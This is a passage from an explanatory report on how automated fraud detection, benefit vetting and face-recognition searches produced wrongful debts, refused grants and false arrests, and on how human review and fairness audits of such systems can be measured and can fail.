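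An audit reviewed 22,427 cases in which the software alone had found fraud, and found that 93% of the accusations were wrong. This percentage is the false discovery rate. In a wider review finished in 2017, the agency reversed about 85% of some 40,000 fully automated findings and 44% of some 22,600 findings in which staff had played a part. The gap between those two rates is not a clean measure of what staff contributed, because they may have handled different kinds of case. Some of the claimants whose findings were reversed had still been paid the wrong amount because of an honest mistake.

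The agency could have caught most of these errors by asking the employer for weekly wages before it accused anyone. It later refunded about $21 million, and in 2022 Michigan agreed to pay another $20 million to settle a class action. A court gave the settlement final approval in January 2024, a decade after the first accusations.

Unemployment agencies have to look for fraud. Gilman cites a federal estimate that thieves took between $100 billion and $135 billion of American unemployment benefits during the pandemic, or 11% to 15% of everything paid out. Organised criminals took much of this by filing claims under stolen identities, which agencies cannot detect by averaging a real worker's wages over a quarter.

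### Robodebt: how an average becomes a debt

Australia's Robodebt scheme made the same error on a larger scale. The worker in the earlier example earned A$26,000 in half a year, and the scheme counted A$1,000 of false income in each of the 13 fortnights they spent on benefits.

In 2016 a single unemployed person received about A$528 a fortnight. The first A$104 of earnings made no difference, the next A$150 reduced the payment by 50 cents per dollar, and anything above A$254 reduced it by 60 cents per dollar. On the imaginary A$1,000, the reduction for each fortnight is

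150 × 0.50 + 746 × 0.60 = A$522.60

Over 13 fortnights, that adds up to a debt of about A$6,794 for a person who owes nothing. The department often added a 10% recovery fee, which would raise the bill to about A$7,470. Averaging is accurate for people whose pay stays the same all year, but they seldom claim unemployment benefit. The method was least accurate for the casual and seasonal workers it mostly affected.

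Before Robodebt, staff who noticed a mismatch could get payslips from the employer and work out whether there was a debt. The new scheme asked the claimant to explain the mismatch, sometimes for a job held several years earlier, and used the average if no explanation arrived. This let the department go from about 20,000 cases a year to about 20,000 a week. At an hour per case, checking that many with employers would take more than 500 full-time staff, which helps explain why the department was tempted to skip the step.

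Deanna Amato, one of the people who sued the government, had her tax refund taken to put toward a debt of more than A$2,700 that it said she owed. When officials finally obtained her pay records, the debt fell to less than two dollars. The government conceded in November 2019 that an average alone could not establish that she owed anything. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, reported in 2023 that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It had heard evidence from mothers whose sons had taken their own lives after receiving debt demands.

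In 2021 the Federal Court approved a settlement over the unlawful debts, which it estimated at A$1.76 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. It agreed to refund this money, cancel the remaining debts and pay A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

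Even a correct flag can ruin someone. The Dutch tax authority paid parents an advance towards childcare and settled the exact amount later. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to give applications a risk score between 0 and 1. Officials examined the applications with the highest scores but weren't told why they had scored high. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority ruled in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and in 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million. Officials had also used nationality to look for organised fraud among groups of parents.

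After the model selected a family, officials commonly reclaimed the whole year's allowance if the parents could not prove that they had paid their full share of the childcare bill, or if a signature was missing. A family that had received €10,000 and was €300 short on its own contribution could owe all €10,000. The tax authority also labelled many parents deliberate or grossly negligent offenders, and often refused them a repayment plan for that reason.

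Parents could appeal, but until October 2019 the country's highest administrative court accepted that the law required full repayment. The tax authority could have prevented most of the harm by reclaiming only the amount in dispute, as the court eventually allowed. A more accurate model would not have helped a family whose paperwork actually contained a small error.

A parliamentary committee published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. By 2025 about 70,000 parents had asked for redress, and the authorities had recognised roughly 40,000 of them as victims. Each recognised victim is entitled to at least €30,000. Some have waited years for a full assessment of their losses.

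### A refused grant in South Africa

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month, about US$23, to people with almost no other means. Its vetting software produces a false positive when it refuses an eligible person. An official who describes the software as a tool for finding eligible people would call the same mistake a false negative. A low "false positive rate" in a brochure may therefore refer to how often the grant is paid to people who are not entitled to it.

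Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), by the legal scholar Mark Gaffley, describes how the refusals came about. Under regulations of April 2022, people could apply only online, and software checked their bank accounts and government databases. The software could count any deposit as income, even R700 that a woman had borrowed from her sister or money she had received on behalf of a neighbour. Appeals were also online only, so they were little help to people who had struggled with the first form.

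The government estimated that 18.3 million people were in the target group. Some 16 million people benefited when the grant began, but by 2022 the number had fallen to 5.6 million, less than a third of the target group. Bad data does not account for all of the fall, because the 2022 rules also lowered the income limit for a time and some people will have found work. The published totals do not show how many refusals were wrong. Finding out would require checking the bank statements of a random sample of refused applicants.

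The High Court ruled in January 2025 that several of the regulations were unconstitutional, including those that authorised the automated bank and database checks. The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal listed the case for 25 August 2026. In Gaffley's reading, automated decisions are not unlawful in themselves, but the state has to monitor them. A caseworker could have caught the typical error here by asking what the deposit was for.

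Money collected on a false debt can be refunded with interest. Late payment is a weaker remedy for a wrongly refused grant, because someone who went without R370 in a particular month still had to find food that month, even if the money arrives two years later.

### Angela Lipps: 163 days in jail

Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother from Tennessee, was jailed over bank thefts in North Dakota, a state she says she had never visited. News reports describe her detention as five months or nearly six. IBTimes UK's *Grandma Jailed for 5 Months After Facial Recognition Error* dates it from 14 July to 24 December 2025, a total of 163 days. She spent the first 108 days in a Tennessee jail, according to Tampa Free Press' *Face of a Stranger*, which leaves 55 in North Dakota. Part of her time in Tennessee also involved alleged probation violations from an earlier, unrelated case, so the face search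 may not account for all 108 days.

The thief had used a fake identity card. An investigator in the neighbouring city of West Fargo ran the photograph on that card through face recognition software, which returned a picture of Lipps from social media. A fake card may not show the face of the person who carries it, so even a correct match would not have proved who was in the bank. The police chief later acknowledged that Fargo's detectives had wrongly assumed that West Fargo had also searched with the surveillance pictures of the thief (Lacsina, in *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million*). In her lawsuit, Lipps alleges that the woman in those pictures differed from her in build, features and tattoos. A Fargo detective nevertheless asked for a warrant, and a judge signed it.

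Before asking for the warrant, the detective could have sought evidence of where Lipps was on the days of the thefts. Bank records showed that she was in Tennessee and took five minutes to review, according to PPC Land's *AI facial recognition locked up the wrong woman for 5 months*. The detective did not learn that she was in custody in North Dakota until 5 December, more than a month after she arrived there. Tennessee officials reportedly did not tell North Dakota until October that they were holding her, but her lawyers say they have seen an email that gave notice on the day of her arrest (The Jerusalem Post).

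A North Dakota court set her bail at $100,000, which she could not pay. By the time prosecutors dropped the charges, she had lost her home and her car, according to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026). She is suing the city and the detective for $10 million. Fargo police have stopped using information from West Fargo's system and now supervise face recognition leads more closely.

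### Jacksonville: when a line-up repeats the error

Police in and around Jacksonville, Florida, have arrested at least three innocent people after face searches. Robert Dillon, a crabber from Fort Myers, spent a night in jail in August 2024 on a charge of trying to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) represents him, and its *First Amended Complaint* (2026) gives his side of the case, which no court has yet tested.

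A sheriff's employee had used grainy surveillance pictures to search for the suspect's face, probably in a state database of more than 38 million images, and Dillon came up as a possible match. A restaurant worker then picked his photograph out of a line-up, though according to the complaint that worker had not seen the crime. The officer who applied for the warrant allegedly left out most of the evidence that Dillon was not the suspect. Staff had described the suspect as a "regular", but Dillon lived more than 300 miles away, and a search of number plate records had found no sign of his vehicles in the area.

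A line-up of this kind tends to repeat the software's match, even though it looks like a second piece of evidence. The software picks the innocent person because he resembles the culprit. The police then add photographs of other people who resemble the innocent person but usually look less like the culprit than he does, so a witness who chooses the closest face will choose the innocent person.

Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all face search leads are right. A witness picks the candidate 80% of the time if he is the culprit, and 60% of the time if he is an innocent lookalike. After the witness has picked him, the probability that he is guilty is

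(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 57%

The identification has raised the probability that the suspect is the culprit only from 50% to 57%. If the suspect had been named in an anonymous tip and looked no more like the culprit than the others in the line-up, the witness might wrongly pick him only 15% of the time. The same identification would then raise the probability to 84%.

A face search and a line-up also led to the arrest of Jalil Richardson of Charlotte, North Carolina. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office connected him to the sale of a stolen car, and he spent nearly three months in jail. His lawyer says records show he was at work hundreds of miles away (San Antonio Observer's *Florida Police Used AI to Jail A Black Man*). The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) adds that he lost his job, home and custody of his children before prosecutors dropped the charges.

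The third man, called "Nick" in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026), was at work in a supermarket when deputies handcuffed him in front of customers. They accused him of using the internet to entice a 13-year-old girl. The case cost him $45,000, and a court separated him from his young daughter for a time. A judge later ordered officials to erase the record, but a police report that should have been erased remained.

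The next table covers six of the known American cases, with details from the complaint, press reports and Yu and Wessler's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*. The last column lists evidence the police had or could have obtained before the arrest.

| Person arrested | Time in custody | Evidence that pointed elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Kimberlee Williams, 2021 | Six months | Social media posts that placed her in Oklahoma, not Maryland |
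| Angela Lipps, 2025 | 163 days | Bank records from Tennessee |
| Jalil Richardson | Nearly three months | Work records, according to his lawyer |
| Nijeer Parks, 2019 | Ten days | DNA and fingerprint tests that police did not wait for |
| Michael Oliver, 2019 | Three days | Tattoos covering both arms, unlike the suspect |
| Robert Dillon, 2024 | One night | Number plate records and his distance from the restaurant |

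### The Osorio ruling and the count of known cases

Alain Vizcay Osorio lived in Nebraska when police arrested him in 2024 over a bad cheque in Florence, Kentucky. A detective had run a still from the bank's camera through face recognition software. The software returned an old booking photograph of Osorio and the Facebook profile of a different man, according to Uniting Now (2026), in *Federal Judge Rules Detective Can Be Sued for Jailing Man*. Osorio's lawsuit does not explain why the detective chose Osorio. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025, after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank.

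On 6 November 2026, federal judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the suit. He held that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", as ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports, citing Reuters. He also denied the detective qualified immunity, which protects officials from lawsuits unless they broke clearly established law. He saw good reason to think that no warrant would have been issued if the detective had explained how he arrived at Osorio's name.

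At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling does not establish what the detective did. He denies wrongdoing. The ruling comes from a trial court and does not bind other judges. Police in Florence and Jacksonville Beach already had policies that a match was only a lead. The ruling matters because officers who ignore such a policy may face personal consequences.

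In 2024 the ACLU knew of at least seven wrongful arrests in the United States that followed a false face match. Yu and Wessler counted 14 by April 2026, and the ACLU's total reached 15 in June. Its lists do not include Osorio and Nick, so there have been at least 17 such arrests.

The true number is almost certainly higher, because a case can be counted only after the person arrested learns about the face search, and someone who pleads guilty to avoid months in jail may never ask about one. Kimberlee Williams's arrest in June 2021 did not become public until April 2026. A bank's investigator had sent a picture of a fraudster to an email list, and somebody on the list ran a face search and replied with Williams's name. The investigator told one county's police that the match came from face recognition, but wrote to police in two other counties only that someone had "recognized" her. The police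 then left the software out of their warrant application.

Seventeen cases are also very few compared with the number of searches American police must have run since 2019, and a defender of the technology can fairly point to the murderers and rapists it has helped to find. But nobody can calculate an error rate, because the numbers of wrongful arrests and searches are both unknown.

### How well people check what software suggests

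Operators usually answer criticism of their software by saying that a human makes the decision, which was literally true of most of the arrests above. An officer compared two pictures, a witness sometimes picked a photograph, and a judge signed the warrant. Experiments help explain why so many people could miss the same mistake.

Comparing unfamiliar faces is hard, and ordinary practice does little to help. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) asked participants to decide whether the person in a passport application appeared in a list of candidate faces, like those Australian passport staff use to look for identity fraud. Participants made errors on more than half of the adult faces. Passport officers who did this work daily were no better than students, while specially trained examiners outperformed both groups by 20 percentage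 points. According to Dillon's complaint, professional examiners have an average error rate of about 30% on such tasks. Few of the detectives who receive a match have comparable training.

A suggested answer also changes what people think they see. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (2020), Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin asked 376 volunteers to rate how alike two faces were. Some pairs were labelled with an earlier verdict on whether the faces belonged to the same person. The labels shifted ratings by a full step on the scale. Volunteers could still tell alike and unlike pairs apart just as well, but they were more willing to call a pair a match if it was labelled a match. The effect was the same whether they thought the verdict came from a computer or a person. Any confident suggestion, including a colleague's, may therefore sway a police officer comparing faces.

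Studies of risk scores are mostly discouraging too. Green and Chen, in *Disparate Interactions* (2019), gave members of the public information about criminal defendants and asked them to predict who would fail to return to court or be arrested again. People who saw a risk score still predicted less accurately than the score alone, and they were bad at telling when it was right. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), examined real bail decisions and found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of those judges made overrides that were no better than chance.

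The most recent of these studies, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025), is a randomised trial in an American court. It compared cases in which a judge received a risk assessment with cases in which the judge did not. The assessment did not make cash bail decisions measurably more accurate, and replacing the judge with the algorithm made them worse. This result is hard to reconcile with the previous study, and the difference may come from the particular court or tool. Results from elsewhere may therefore not hold for an operator's own staff.

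Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, especially on decision tasks. The combination tended to help where people alone were better than the software. A reviewer is therefore most likely to be useful when they have information that the software lacks.

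A child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provides encouraging evidence for this. Its staff use a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the software display some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), found that staff overrode the recommendation more often when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The staff did not know about the fault, but they had the caller's account and the family's records.

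Officials do not always trust a computer more than a person. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. In the second experiment, people were more likely to follow advice that matched an ethnic stereotype, but the civil servants in the third were not. The researchers suggest that awareness of the recent childcare benefits affair had made the civil servants more careful.

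### What makes a review real

A reviewer needs evidence that did not come from the software. For a suspected debt, this means payslips from the employer; for an arrest, something that places the suspect near the crime. Comparing the two photographs again does not count, and neither does a line-up built around the software's candidate. In the bail study, the small group of judges who did better than the algorithm seemed to make better use of information the algorithm lacked.

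Such evidence takes time to collect. Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018) gave forensic face examiners up to three months to compare 20 difficult pairs of photographs, using their normal tools, and the examiners did very well. A clerk who has to clear a hundred flags in a morning can't examine each one as carefully. An operator that cannot give each flag enough time should raise the threshold for flagging.

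It also helps if reviewers form their own view before they see the software's answer. Phillips and colleagues found that averaging one examiner's rating with the best algorithm's was more accurate than averaging two examiners' ratings. This worked because the examiner and the algorithm had judged the pictures separately. The British benefits department hides the model's score from its reviewers for a similar reason. A police force cannot hide that a face search produced a candidate, but it can ask a second officer to go through the same list without knowing which face the first officer preferred.

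A reviewer who finds a mistake must be able to correct it. If overruling a flag takes a form and a supervisor's signature while confirming it takes one click, tired staff will confirm it. The managers of the building that refused Mary Louis could not override her SafeRent score, so nothing she told them could have changed the decision. European law gives people a right to human intervention in some automated decisions, but that right helps little if the person who intervenes has no authority to change the outcome.

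An operator can run a seeded test on its reviewers too. If it adds 50 flags that it knows to be false to the queue and the reviewers reject 20, the review catches about 40% of false flags. At that rate, if the real queue contains 600 false flags, about 360 innocent people will still face the penalty. Few operators publish this rate, so people who are told that "a human decides" usually can't tell how often reviewers catch false flags.

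The last protection is an appeal that comes before the penalty. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1970 that a state must offer a hearing before it stops someone's welfare payments. Gilman considers such hearings vital but doubts they are enough, because each one deals with a single person while the software repeats the same error thousands of times. A hearing also does little for a claimant who cannot find out how the software reached its result. Both objections are sound. An agency that loses several similar appeals should therefore stop the whole batch of cases and look for a common cause. It also should not treat silence as an admission, as MiDAS did, because people who have moved or changed their email address also fail to reply. Waiting for the appeal costs the agency some money, because a few real fraudsters will spend what they received before the agency can recover it.

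Nobody can appeal against an arrest before it happens, so the judge has to check for mistakes before signing the warrant. The judge can do this only if the police disclose that the suspect's name came from a face search, how good the picture was, and any evidence they have found that contradicts the match. Detroit went further in its settlement with Robert Williams, whom its officers had wrongly arrested in 2020. Its police may no longer request a warrant based only on a face search and a line-up.

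## Measuring whether one group is flagged, or wrongly flagged, more often

Operators often call their software fair because it applies the same formula to everyone. The police face searches showed that a single threshold can still produce very different error rates for Black women and white women. To find out whether a fraud model or a tenant score does something similar, an auditor needs four kinds of data:

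- Flags: a record of everyone the system scored, including the people it passed.
- Checked outcomes: what staff found when they looked into each case, and the definition they used.
- Group membership: each person's sex, age, ethnicity or other trait of interest.
- A random control sample, to compare with the flagged cases.

The control sample is the easiest to leave out, because the flagged cases already seem to provide plenty of outcomes. Suppose a benefits office receives 10,000 claims from each of two groups, A and B. Its model flags 600 claims from A and 300 from B, and half the flags in each group are correct. Those records are consistent with at least two quite different situations.

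| | 10% of claims in both groups contain an error | 20% in group A and 10% in group B contain an error |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate, A and B | 30% and 15% | 15% and 15% |
| False positive rate, A and B | 3.3% and 1.7% | 3.8% and 1.7% |

If both groups make errors equally often, the model flags group A twice as often without good reason. If group A makes twice as many errors, the extra flags match the extra errors, but people in group A who made no errors are still wrongly flagged more than twice as often as those in group B. Staff find 300 errors in group A and 150 in group B in both cases, so an official can't conclude from these counts alone that group A makes twice as many errors. The difference may only reflect where staff looked.

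A control sample also has to include enough people from each group. If 100 of 1,000 random checks are on members of a small minority and staff find ten errors among them, the group's true error rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 18%. The office can check more people from small groups and weight the results to correct for the oversampling.

### Filling in missing group data

The simplest way to learn someone's ethnicity or disability is to ask, but people who decline to answer may differ from those who answer. For example, a claimant who expects unfair treatment may be the least willing to state their ethnicity. DWP requires a 70% response rate, which guards against this problem but leaves the department with no results for most traits. A separate survey of a few thousand randomly chosen claimants, with reminders and a promise that the answers will not affect their claims, would be better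 than having no results.

The auditor can instead link the cases to records that already contain the trait, such as a census or a population register. Linking fails more often for people who have moved or changed their names. The SAVE citizenship checks had this problem with naturalised citizens, so records may be missing most often for the group that most needs study.

A third method estimates ethnicity from a person's name and address. Suppose 30% of people with a certain surname are Black and 70% are white. One of them lives in a district where 60% of residents are Black and 40% white, in a country where the split is 15% to 85%. The odds that this person is Black are

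(0.30 / 0.70) × (0.60 / 0.40) / (0.15 / 0.85) ≈ 3.6 to 1

or a probability of about 78%. The calculation assumes that, within each ethnic group, a person's surname has nothing to do with where they live.

Errors in these estimates can make a disparity look smaller or larger than it is. Suppose a model flags 2% of one group and 1% of another group of the same size, and the estimates assign a random fifth of each group to the other. The auditor would measure rates of 1.8% and 1.2%, a ratio of 1.5 instead of 2. But if the model flags residents of poor districts more often, whatever their ethnicity, and the estimates count many white residents of those districts as Black, the measured gap may be too large. An auditor should test the estimates on people whose ethnicity is known from a survey. Names and addresses are almost useless for studying disability.

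### Levels of access

What an auditor can find out also depends on how much the operator hands over.

| What the auditor receives | What the auditor can test | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Published totals | How often the system flags people, and perhaps its precision | Differences between groups |
| Scores for test cases that the auditor submits | Whether changing one detail, such as a postcode, changes the score | Whether flags on real people are right |
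| Case records with flags, outcomes and groups | Differences in flags and precision; with a control sample, also in error rates | Which inputs cause a difference |
| A list of inputs and technical documents | Which inputs might act as proxies | How much each input matters |
| The working model and its training data | What happens when the auditor removes an input or changes the threshold | Whether flags are right, unless outcomes come with it |

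Even with the full model, researchers need data on outcomes to measure whether one group is wrongly flagged more often. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that has studied welfare algorithms across Europe, obtained working code in the Netherlands and France but never learned whether flagged people had done anything wrong. In Sweden it obtained the outcomes but not the code, so it could measure the disparities but not explain them.

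Some regulators get confidential access, as the IMA did for the advances model, but can publish only their conclusions. These inspections are useful, but the public cannot check the results.

### Sweden's parental benefit

Sweden pays a temporary benefit to parents who miss work to look after a sick child. The Social Insurance Agency used a machine learning model to score applicants and sent those with the highest scores to investigators. The newsroom Lighthouse Reports spent three years from October 2021 asking the agency about its models, and the agency refused nearly all its requests. Lighthouse then asked the inspectorate that supervises the agency. The inspectorate had studied the model in 2018, and it released the dataset the agency had withheld.

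The data covered 6,129 people whom the agency investigated in 2017. The agency had picked 1,047 at random, and the model had chosen the other 5,082. The data also recorded whether investigators found a mistake in each person's application. The random sample let Lighthouse Reports estimate how many people in each group had made no mistake, and so how often the model wrongly flagged them.

The table gives each measure as a ratio between two groups, with 1 meaning no difference.

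| Groups compared | Flag rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women to men | over 1.5 | over 1.7 | 0.93 |
| Foreign background to Swedish background | close to 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.20 |
| No degree to degree | over 3.3 | over 3 | 1.19 |
| Income below median to above median | 2.97 | over 3 | 1.09 |

A person has a foreign background in this data if they, or both their parents, were born abroad.

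The ratios are large, but everyone's chance of being flagged was small. Men made up about 44% of the random sample. If the same share held for all 977,730 applicants, about 430,000 were men and 548,000 were women. With a flag ratio of 1.5, the model would have selected about 1,740 of the men (0.41%) and 3,340 of the women (0.61%). An auditor should report these rates beside the ratio, because a ratio of 1.5 could also describe rates of 40% and 60%.

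In the random sample, which was fairly small at about 460 men and 590 women, women did not make more mistakes than men. If roughly a fifth of applications contained a mistake, as the agency's caseworkers found in a random sample, women's true rate could still be up to about 1.3 times men's, with the difference hidden by chance. Even that would not explain a flag ratio above 1.5.

The results for people with a foreign background are harder to interpret. The model's flags were correct more often for them than for people with a Swedish background. Yet among people who had made no mistake, those with a foreign background were 2.4 times as likely to face an investigation. Both results are correct, though an official who wants reliable flags would emphasise the first and an innocent parent the second. When groups differ in how often they make mistakes, a model generally cannot equalise both the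 accuracy of its flags and the risk of investigation for people who made no mistake.

The inspectorate used a test that allows for such differences. It compared each group's share of the mistakes in the random sample with its share of the mistakes that the model found. Women, people with a foreign background, people without a degree and people on lower incomes all had a larger share of the mistakes the model found than of those in the random sample. So differences in how often each group made mistakes did not fully explain the model's results. The inspectorate concluded that the model "in its current design does not pass for equal treatment".

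The data on mistakes did not separate honest errors from fraud. In its fraud estimates, the agency treated any application with two or more wrongly paid days as fraudulent, without establishing whether the parent had meant to cheat. Under that rule, nearly a quarter of applications with mistakes count as fraud, but Lighthouse Reports calculated that a four-day threshold would reduce the share to just over 6%.

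### Why the model passes the Swedish agency's own test

The agency rejected the inspectorate's finding and questioned whether the test behind it was an accepted one. The agency later designed its own fairness procedure, which Lighthouse Reports obtained and applied to the 2017 data.

The first step compares a group's share of the random sample with its share of the people the model selected. A group fails if its share has doubled or halved, or has changed by more than 30 percentage points. With a flag ratio of 1.5, women's share rises from 56% to about 66%, so they pass. Women's share can't double, since it would exceed 100%, and the model would first fail when men's share halved, from 44% to 22%. The model could therefore select about 3.5 women for every man, making a woman about 2.8 times as likely to be chosen as a man, before anyone had to look further.

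Only a group that fails the first step goes on to the second, which compares its share of the people selected with its share of the correct flags. The group fails if the two shares differ by more than ten percentage points. People with a degree were the only group to fail the first step, because their share had halved, and they passed the second. Women did not reach the second step, but they made up about 66% of the people selected and about 64% of the correct flags, because precision was slightly lower for them. For women to fail it, flags on men would have to be right more than 1.5 times as often as flags on women.

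After two failures, a unit in the agency's legal department receives the results and decides whether to use the model anyway. The procedure also examines one trait at a time, so it could miss a problem that affects mainly women with a foreign background. Lighthouse Reports could not test for this either, because it received the data for each trait separately.

The agency did not dispute the newsroom's figures. It replied that a higher rate of wrong selection is no disadvantage, because a human investigator always makes the final decision. This is a weak answer, since an innocent parent still has to go through the investigation. When reporters asked why it had an equal treatment procedure, the agency said that having one was "appropriate". It made a better case for the model itself, arguing that its models are more accurate than random selection and that it has a duty to stop incorrect payments.

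The agency confirmed that it uses the procedure but would not disclose how often or with what results. It also refused to release data from after 2017, saying this would help people evade its checks. It did not explain how knowing the flag rate for women would help a parent do so. Without newer data, outsiders cannot tell whether the 2017 disparities persisted.

### Britain's assessment of benefit advances

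DWP has published more than the Swedish agency, but not the underlying rates. Its fairness assessment of the advances model covers requests from April 2024 to March 2025 and keeps one request per claimant, so that repeat applicants do not count more than others. For each group, DWP divides the flag rate and the precision by those of a comparison group, which is always the group with the most requests. It calls the two results "relative likelihoods".

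| Group | Compared with | Flag rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25 to 34 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45 to 54 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35 to 44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
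| People who reported an illness | People who did not | 0.37 | 0.55 |

DWP calls a disparity "notable" if the ratio of two groups' rates is below 0.80 or above 1.25. A ratio of 0.80 means that one group's rate is four-fifths of the other's, and 1.25 is the same gap with the groups swapped. These thresholds come from the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb from American hiring guidance, and a disparity that falls between them can still be unlawful.

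If the model flags a group more often and a larger share of those flags are correct, DWP regards this as a good sign, because the model may be finding more fraud in that group. DWP adds that this would not mean the group is more dishonest, because fraudsters lie about their circumstances and may imitate the claims of honest people in that group. DWP looks further when a group is flagged more often but a smaller share of the flags are correct, or the reverse. For the older age groups, it concluded that the model "is not working as effectively as we would expect", and it promised to retrain the model to reduce the disparities for age and nationality.

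Checking only whether the ratios are above or below 1 can hide a problem. The model flagged couples slightly less often than single claimants, but a flag on a couple was only about a quarter as likely to be right. DWP counts this as consistent because both ratios are below 1, even though the result for couples is much worse than the one for non-UK nationals.

DWP does not publish false positive rates, but its ratios allow a rough estimate. If *r* is the ratio of flag rates, *k* the ratio of precision and *p* the precision in the comparison group, then the ratio of wrong flags per request is

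*r*(1 − *kp*) / (1 − *p*)

The department has not released *p*, so the next table tries two values.

| Group | Ratio of wrong flags if *p* is 10% | Ratio of wrong flags if *p* is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Non-UK nationals | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | 2.9 | 4.0 |
| Couples | 0.9 | 1.5 |

Among people whose requests reviewers approved, non-UK nationals were more than twice as likely as UK nationals to have been checked first, whatever share of flags were right. They carried this extra burden even though flagged requests were refused at the same rate in both groups. Whether couples are wrongly flagged more often than single claimants depends on the share of flags that are right, which DWP withholds. If that share is more than about 21% for single claimants, couples receive more wrong flags per request, despite receiving fewer flags overall.

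### Statistical significance and size

DWP labels each ratio for both statistical significance and size. The flag ratio of 1.13 for people aged 25 to 34 is significant but not "notable", meaning the department considers the difference real but too small to matter.

Statistical significance and the ratio of flag rates can disagree, because significance depends heavily on the number of cases. Suppose a model scores 500,000 people in each of two groups and flags 2.0% of one and 2.1% of the other. The difference is highly significant, though the ratio is only 1.05. If the model instead scores 200 people in each group and flags four in one and eight in the other, the ratio is 2, but chance could easily have produced it. An auditor who looked only at significance would therefore report the trivial gap and dismiss the one that might be serious.

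Lighthouse Reports used bootstrapping to test the statistical significance of its Swedish results. It built a new dataset by drawing cases at random from the data, putting each one back before the next draw, and repeated this 10,000 times. If a difference between two groups keeps the same direction in nearly all the new datasets, it is unlikely to depend on a few unusual cases. The method assumes that the original cases are representative, and it cannot correct wrongly recorded outcomes.

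A ratio can also mislead about the size of a disparity. If a model flags 2% of one group and 1% of another, the ratio of flag rates is 2, which is outside DWP's band. But the model also passes 98% of the first group and 99% of the second, and the ratio of those rates is 0.99, which is inside the band. Flag rates of 50% and 42% give a ratio of 1.19, which is not "notable", although the first group receives 80 more flags per 1,000 people. It is therefore best to publish the rate in each group, the difference, the ratio and a range of uncertainty. DWP used 95% confidence intervals in its calculations, but its tables give only the ratios and labels.

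DWP advises caution about the ratio of 49.24 for people aged 66 and over because they make up only 0.1% of the data, but chance alone cannot explain a ratio that large. People of that age can claim Universal Credit only in unusual circumstances, such as through a younger partner. The model may flag them because their claims are so rare. Flags on this group were right less than a quarter as often as flags on people aged 35 to 44, so the model was working badly for them.

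### The outcome test and how it can mislead

Economists call the comparison of precision between groups the "outcome test". An operator who is too ready to suspect one group will flag many of its members on weak grounds, so a smaller share of those flags will turn out to be right. By this test, the Swedish model flagged women slightly too readily, but not people with a foreign background. The British model passes the test for nationality but fails it for couples and older people.

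The test is attractive because it needs only flagged cases and their outcomes. But it can mislead because it compares averages, while a threshold affects the people closest to it. The invented claims below show how this can happen.

| Group | Number of claims | Chance that each contains an error |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 80% |
| A | 100 | 20% |
| B | 100 | 50% |
| B | 100 | 20% |

An operator that flags every claim with a risk above 40% treats both groups identically. Yet 80% of its flags are right in group A and only 50% in group B, so the outcome test would suggest bias against group B. A second operator flags all 200 claims in group A but only the riskier half of group B. In each group, 50% of its flags are right, so the test would show no bias. But it flags 100 people in group A whose risk is only 20% and does not flag the people in group B with the same risk.

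The test fails here because risk varies more within group A. It could fail in Sweden for the same reason. If mistakes among parents with a foreign background were concentrated in a few very risky applications, precision for that group could be high even if the model also flagged many of its members on weak grounds.

An auditor who has the scores can do better by comparing only the flags just above the threshold. If 20% of those flags are correct in one group and 40% in the other, the model is overestimating risk in the first group compared with the second. The comparison requires many cases, because most flags may lie well above the threshold.

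Neither version works if the recorded outcomes are biased. DWP counts a flag as right when a reviewer refuses the payment. If reviewers were more willing to refuse foreign claimants, the refusal rates could be equal even though more of the flagged foreign claimants were honest. Hiding the score from reviewers does not prevent this, because they can still see the claim. To check, the department could ask a second reviewer to decide a sample of the same cases with names and nationalities removed.

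### The department's case and its critics

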